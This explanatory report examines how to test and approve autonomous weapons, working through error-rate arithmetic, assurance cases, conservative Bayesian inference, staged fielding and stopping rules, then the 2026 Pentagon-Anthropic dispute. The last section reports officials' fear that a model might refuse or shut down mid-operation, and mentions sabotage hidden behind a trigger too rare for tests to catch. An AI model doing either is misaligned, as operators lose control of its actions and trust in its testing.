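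People can share faults too. Lewis and Ilachinski describe soldiers who used green lasers to warn approaching drivers. Some drivers took green as a signal to proceed, and the soldiers fired on them when they didn't stop.

Correcting a fault limits the harm only if the army notices it quickly. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 attacks a day and a fault makes five of them wrongful. If investigators recognise one wrongful attack in ten, the fleet will make about ten over two days before investigators record the first. If developers then need ten days to correct the software and the drones keep flying, the fleet will make another 50. Grounding the fleet at once would prevent those 50, but commanders may be reluctant to do that in the middle of a battle.

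A software update meant to make drones safer could make every one of them more dangerous overnight. Forces in Afghanistan made a similar mistake when they stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm then rose overall, because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

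## Combining the evidence into a decision

An official deciding whether to approve an autonomous weapon might have the results of 3,000 range trials, the classifier's scores on stored images, a simulator's estimate and the service record of an older model. The four error rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things in different conditions. British defence projects often combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

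### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, on behalf of the defence laboratory Dstl. A case starts with a claim about the system. The evidence consists of facts, such as those in a test report, and the argument explains why they support the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to settle, so a case breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

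Developers have to justify each step that breaks a safety claim into narrower ones. If they replace "the robot is safe" with "the robot meets its 40 safety requirements", they also have to show that the requirements are clear, valid and complete. Otherwise a robot could meet all 40 and still shoot a man on crutches because no requirement covered that case.

In the templates, a "defeater" is a doubt that could undo a claim. Some defeaters are reasons to think the claim is false, such as a video of the robot firing over a fence that it supposedly can't fire over. Others only weaken the support for the claim, such as the fact that every trial took place in summer. The writers can answer a defeater with new evidence or further claims, or explain why it doesn't apply. To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts, and they suggest writing a counter-case to try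 to refute the claim.

Nobody has a settled method for turning a list of doubts into a number. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic, and in many cases assessors judge whether a doubt still matters. Two assessors could so disagree about the same case, but they should at least be able to say which doubt they disagree about.

The templates are also written for an unarmed transport vehicle or surveillance drone, for which there is "limited tension between operational needs and safety". The tension is substantial for an armed robot, because a threshold that spares more civilians also lets more attackers through.

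### A sentry robot between two fences

Suppose an army wants an armed robot to guard the strip of ground between two fences around an ammunition depot. At night it may fire at armed intruders in the strip. The main claim is that it will make no more than one wrongful engagement in 50,000 nights at this depot. A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
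| Shots cannot leave the strip | Tests of a mechanical stop on the gun and of the walls behind the strip | Bullets may ricochet | Fire live rounds with sensors outside the fence |
| Protected people and friendly troops rarely enter at night | Camera logs showing an entry on 8 of 1,000 nights | The logs come from peacetime | Lock the gun if entries become more frequent |
| The robot rarely attacks those who do enter | 2,995 trials with actors and no decision to attack | No actor crawled or limped | Run trials with actors who do |
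| These claims will stay true | Rules for monitoring and retesting | A technician may install an untested update | Lock the gun if the software differs from the tested version |

Assessors can combine the second and third claims by multiplying their upper bounds. To be 95% confident in the result, they can use 97.5% confidence for each bound. The bounds are then about 1.6% for the chance that someone enters on a given night and 0.12% for the chance that the robot attacks that person. The product is about one wrongful engagement in 52,000 nights, assuming no night has more than one entry. Stray shots need a separate allowance, which would probably push the total over the limit unless the walls were very good at stopping them.

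The low bound depends heavily on the fence. Testers would need about 155,000 clean trials to show the same rate without relying on it. If someone cuts a hole in the fence and people enter every night, the bound rises to about one wrongful engagement in 810 nights. The response to the second doubt is therefore a rule for locking the gun, and approval for this depot wouldn't cover another one with a lower fence and a footpath beside it.

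### The least favourable prior

The third claim rests on 2,995 trials, and developers may feel that they deserve some credit for careful design. Bayesian statistics can account for this, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that covers every possible error rate, and few assessors could defend one in that much detail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference that needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal." Of the many priors that fit that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

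If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior contains just two possible error rates. It puts 90% of the probability exactly on the design goal, the worst rate a system that met the goal could have. The other 10% goes just above the permitted limit, where a bad system is hardest to detect. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the design goal and *p* the limit. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the true rate is within the limit is at least:

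θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths caused by driverless cars. The limit was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the design goal was a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts at 90% gives odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11. The number of miles needed is therefore about:

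ln(2.11) / (*p* − ε) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 = 69 million

Trials alone would require 275 million miles without a death, so the prior cuts the driving needed by about three-quarters. An assessor who starts with a probability of only 10% needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

The same formula works for the sentry robot. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a design goal of 1 in 100,000, the results are:

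| Initial confidence that the robot meets its goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method saves trials only for an assessor who starts at about 50% or higher. The assessor in the last row starts at 95% and needs no trials, which is a good reason to ask what that 95% is based on.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a subsystem by conventional methods. I doubt that this carries over well to choosing targets. Holding fire is the weapon's equivalent of a safe stop, but something still has to recognise when to hold fire, and for a surrendering soldier that is again a learned classifier. Even for cars, Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify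 a high enough initial confidence is an unsolved problem.

A single failure can also eliminate the saving in trials, because it may mean the robot is a bad one. If the best conceivable robot errs once in 10 million encounters, an assessor who started at 90% confidence and sees one failure needs about 9,950 trials in total to reach 95%, compared with 4,742 for the ordinary test with one failure.

There is also no single worst prior for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that reusing a prior chosen for a different question leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose the robot has completed 100 clean trials and officials want to know how many wrongful engagements to expect in 10,000 encounters. The two-rate prior above gives about one. The least favourable prior for this question puts the doubtful 10% at an error rate of about 1 in 100, and gives about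 four.

### Fielding in stages

An army can issue an autonomous weapon in stages, starting with a few at one site and expanding only if the results are good. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme of this kind for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". It uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the chance that the next limited period will pass without a failure, and allows more use as the failure-free record grows.

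For a robot with 755 clean trials and an assessor whose starting confidence was 90%, there is at least a 95% chance that the next 1,300 encounters will include no wrongful engagement. If those are clean, the next stage could include about 2,250 encounters. No stage could include more than about 5,100, because even a robot that exactly met its goal would have a 5% chance of an error in that many encounters. These figures hold only if real encounters resemble the trials and investigators notice the errors.

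Limits on numbers matter because expected harm grows in proportion to exposure. Suppose a weapon wrongly classifies one in every 10,000 people it observes, and each weapon observes 20 people a day:

| Weapons in use | People observed in a year | Expected wrongful classifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,300 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 73,000 | 7 |
| 137 | 1 million | 100 |

Some of those classifications won't lead to an attack. If one in 20 did, the largest fleet would make five wrongful attacks a year, even though its error rate looked excellent in testing.

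The army should also set numerical stopping rules before its commanders come to depend on the weapon. For example, if the weapons observe 20,000 people during a stage, investigators should find about two wrongful classifications at the approved rate. A rule to stop at the sixth would have less than a 2% chance of stopping a weapon that errs at the approved rate, and a 93% chance of stopping one that errs five times as often.

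A small fleet takes much longer than a large one to reach the sixth error. One weapon takes nearly three years to observe 20,000 people, while 100 weapons take ten days. But the small fleet does less damage while the army reacts. If the army takes two days to switch the weapons off and the error rate is five times the approved one, 100 weapons will wrongly classify about two more people in that time, and a single weapon will probably classify none wrongly.

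The natural rule is to stop using the weapon after the first wrongful engagement, since waiting for a sixth would be indefensible. Deciding when to resume is harder. If the developers leave the software unchanged and attribute the error to bad luck, they must give the assessor the thousands of extra clean trials calculated above. If they change the software, the old trials count only in part. Either way, the weapon will be out of use for months, which gives commanders a strong motive to describe the first error as something else. Somebody outside the unit should therefore decide whether an engagement was wrongful.

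### People who did not agree to take part

The first stages of fielding are partly an experiment, and the people most at risk never agreed to it. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the dangers and can refuse, but a farmer who lives beside the depot can't refuse and may not know that the robot exists. In the 1,300-encounter stage, planners would accept up to a 5% chance that the robot wrongly attacks somebody.

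One reply is that civilians don't consent to any weapon, and that soldiers guarding the same strip would also make mistakes. This is a good reply if the robot is at least as safe as the soldiers. But the army is fielding the robot in stages because it isn't yet sure the robot is that safe.

The army could first run the robot with its gun locked. Soldiers would guard the strip as before, and the robot would record each time it would have fired. This adds almost no risk for civilians and tests detection, classification and the decision to engage on real passers-by, but it can't show how people would react to an armed robot. The army could also hold the first armed stage somewhere civilians hardly ever go. That would be safer, but the army would learn very little about how likely the robot is to shoot civilians, which is the error that matters most.

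### How much proof is enough

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain, and it doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. He points to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

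Arkin's standard is human performance rather than perfection, which gives testers something to measure, although existing figures for human error are poor. He doesn't claim that machines have reached it, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on fielding autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards. The governor depends on the information it receives, so a rule against shooting civilians won't stop a robot that has classified a civilian as a soldier.

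In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under this test, a weapon that errs once in 10,000 attacks could be unacceptable if nobody knows what causes the errors. One that errs more often might be acceptable if all its errors happen in fog and its users never switch it on in fog. I think this is a useful corrective to relying on a single error rate, though "sufficiently" is as open to argument as the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence".

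The committee also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, so it would reject the sentry robot whatever its test results. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use, and wants a human to be able to supervise and step in. These limits resemble the narrow first stage of a fielding plan, but the committee would make them permanent.

Many campaigners hold that no error rate would be low enough for a machine that kills people, so even 30,000 trials without an error would not satisfy them. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, argues that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes, and that letting it decide to kill offends human dignity even when the target is lawful.

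The usual objection to the dignity argument is that a person killed by a carelessly aimed shell dies with no more dignity than one killed by a machine, and that if machines killed fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more deaths. Campaigners can answer that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they save lives overall. Testing can't settle that disagreement, but it is relevant to another of the campaigners' claims, that machines will fail to tell civilians from fighters. That claim would weaken if the machines improved.

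### What delay costs

American officials have mostly worried about delay. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to test and evaluation, among others, are "now treated as operational risks". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so it appears that the board can waive its testing rules. Those rules would be better protected if Congress wrote them into law, as the Senate bill proposes.

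The pressure is strongest where the threat changes quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that the task force won't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

The same calculation can include both the harm from delay and the risk of error. Suppose a weapon would make 1,000 attacks a month. Officials think there is a 10% chance that its error rate is 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The test range can run 20 trials a day, and the army will not field the weapon if it fails a trial.

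| Decision | Delay | Expected wrongful attacks in the first five months |
|---|---|---|
| Field it now | None | about 5.5 |
| Require 299 clean trials | 15 days | about 0.6 |
| Require 2,995 clean trials | five months | 0 |

If each wrongful attack kills one person, fielding the weapon now is better than waiting five months if it saves more than about one life a month, so Hegseth has a point about long tests. But a two-week test catches most of the really bad weapons, so fielding the weapon without one is better only if it saves about five lives a month. The case for speed supports short tests and staged fielding much more than it supports no test.

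These results depend heavily on the 10% guess. In this count, saving a soldier also offsets killing a civilian, which many people would reject.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

In February 2026 the question of proof became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses of their models. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude.

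The company's chief executive based the refusal on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said nobody has solved a "basic unpredictability" in AI models.

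This resembles the Red Cross committee's worry, but Amodei doesn't share the campaigners' conclusion. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He also called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a podcast that the military is developing procedures that allow more autonomy where the risk is lower, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and said an autonomous interceptor would be low-risk "because it's in space". He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said Anthropic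 offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

Michael also told Pirate Wires that a supplier's own limits were unnecessary because government bodies already impose many restrictions and safety qualification tests. Fortune (2026) reported that he feared depending on a model that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation and leave troops in danger. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

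Michael's examples help his case because they involve so few protected people. An interceptor in space has no civilians in its path. A laser over a base is slightly harder, since the Patriot batteries in Iraq were also defending against incoming weapons when they shot down friendly aircraft. Neither example helps much in judging an armed robot in a market, which a contract for all lawful uses could also cover. Amodei's statement has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish among fully autonomous weapons. Neither man named an error rate, so it is hard to say what test result would have changed either one's mind.

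The practical stakes of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic were also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon. It also said that Congress requires an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

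On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a second court upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one, accepting Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Anthropic petitioned the second court again on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

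At a July hearing, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon does test each new Claude model before approving it, on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compares the answers with those of people. The lawyers were defending a finding about sabotage, which a supplier could hide behind a trigger too rare for any such test to hit, but testers can count ordinary errors without understanding how the model works. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If opacity is a reason to distrust tests of Claude, it is equally a reason to distrust tests of the rival models that the Pentagon may use for any lawful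 purpose, including weapons.
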